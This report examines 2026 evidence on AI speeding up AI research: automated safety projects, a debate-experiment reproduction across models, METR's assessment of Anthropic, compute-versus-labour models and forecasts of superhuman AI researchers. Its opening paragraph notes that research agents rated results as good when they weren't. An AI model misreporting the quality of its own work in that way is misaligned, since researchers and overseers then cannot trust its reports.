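Greenblatt has tried to automate small AI safety projects, and by early 2026 the main obstacle was the agents' poor judgment. They made bad choices or rated results as good when they weren't. They still completed fairly straightforward research tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt often made up for their poor judgment by having them investigate far more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. Abundant AI labour can therefore replace some judgment, at least where a researcher has the resources to try many things.

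A researcher at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, suggests that pass-or-fail tests may hide progress that AI models are already making on judgment. One might expect this progress to be slow, because researchers may need years to learn whether a question was worth asking. The researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. A small network called the judge has to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

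Each model had three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown a sudden jump. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater help its opponent. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 largely succeeded.

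The early attempts were also so bad that an automatic check would have had nothing useful to reward. A task can therefore seem impossible to check only because no model is good enough at it yet. Models that keep proposing unusable research ideas might be improving in the same way.

That is a fair warning against treating repeated failure as a lack of progress, but the experiment involved little research judgment, because somebody else had already chosen the question, designed the method and published the answer. To show that judgment is improving, one would have to ask successive models for new research ideas and have experts grade them without knowing which model produced each one.

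### Google DeepMind and Anthropic report different speed-ups

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but *Decrypt* reported that DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

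The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu meant AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

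Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement, since the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it compared capability over time, though it couldn't cover everything Google had released by mid-November.

The most detailed outside measurement is of Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on the company's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways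 of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them with other companies' models would hide some real progress.

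Outsiders can't inspect much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

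Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In a document released to the public in August, it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

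The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even if METR's estimate is right, it applies to well-specified tasks, so it is evidence for faster research and better models but not for better judgment. Some abilities that people must grade by judgment have also improved quickly, including the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index, but nobody has shown how much of that improvement came from AI speeding up research.

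### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of the same amount. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while added computing power still contributes one, researchers' discoveries must contribute three, so they must come three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

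Making discoveries requires both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, a simple economic model gives

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery would require four times as much labour, and tripling it nine times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This is encouragingly close to Cotra's guess but not strong confirmation, because the programmers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI had helped them.

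Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably didn't keep its computing power for experiments the same. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a slightly different formula from Greenblatt:

rate of discovery ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

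Tripling the rate of discovery through labour alone would require about 7.4 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments also tripled, three times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli's estimate relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw non-public internal data. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more computers because agents had made computers more useful, AI was also indirectly responsible for the extra experiments.

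If AI accounts for 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the normal rate of improvement, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. If it accounts for less than half, the figure is below 1.45. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Superhuman coders and superhuman researchers

In its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project used "superhuman coder" for an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but works faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The group now uses a milestone called Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

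*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. A superhuman coder can write the code for any experiment that somebody describes, but a superhuman researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

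The current definitions compare the total value of AI and human workers, so an AI could reach either milestone without being better than people at every part of the job. It might make more mistakes than people in choosing experiments but run so many good ones that the company would still prefer it. A Superhuman AI Researcher could also be a poor editor or tax adviser. The project uses a separate term, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

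In November 2026, all the forecasters in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In their most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November was less than 4%. METR's report was the biggest reason they changed their forecasts.

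They made their new forecast in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
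| Use the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and the February date depends on attributing a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. If Tadepalli is right about AI's share, the full model would have to use a much smaller speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also found that the predicted date gets later if the simulations must show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

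The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, he expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive before mid-2028. The group had earlier overestimated the pace of progress: *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, later revised to about 75%. But if METR's estimates are right, AI's contribution to the speed of research is now five months ahead of that scenario.

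The February forecast also makes a generous assumption about AI's judgment. In the median simulation, AI already matched a median researcher's judgment in September 2026. But the leading public models still showed poor research judgment in Epoch AI's November tests. Unreleased models may do better, but Epoch didn't test them.
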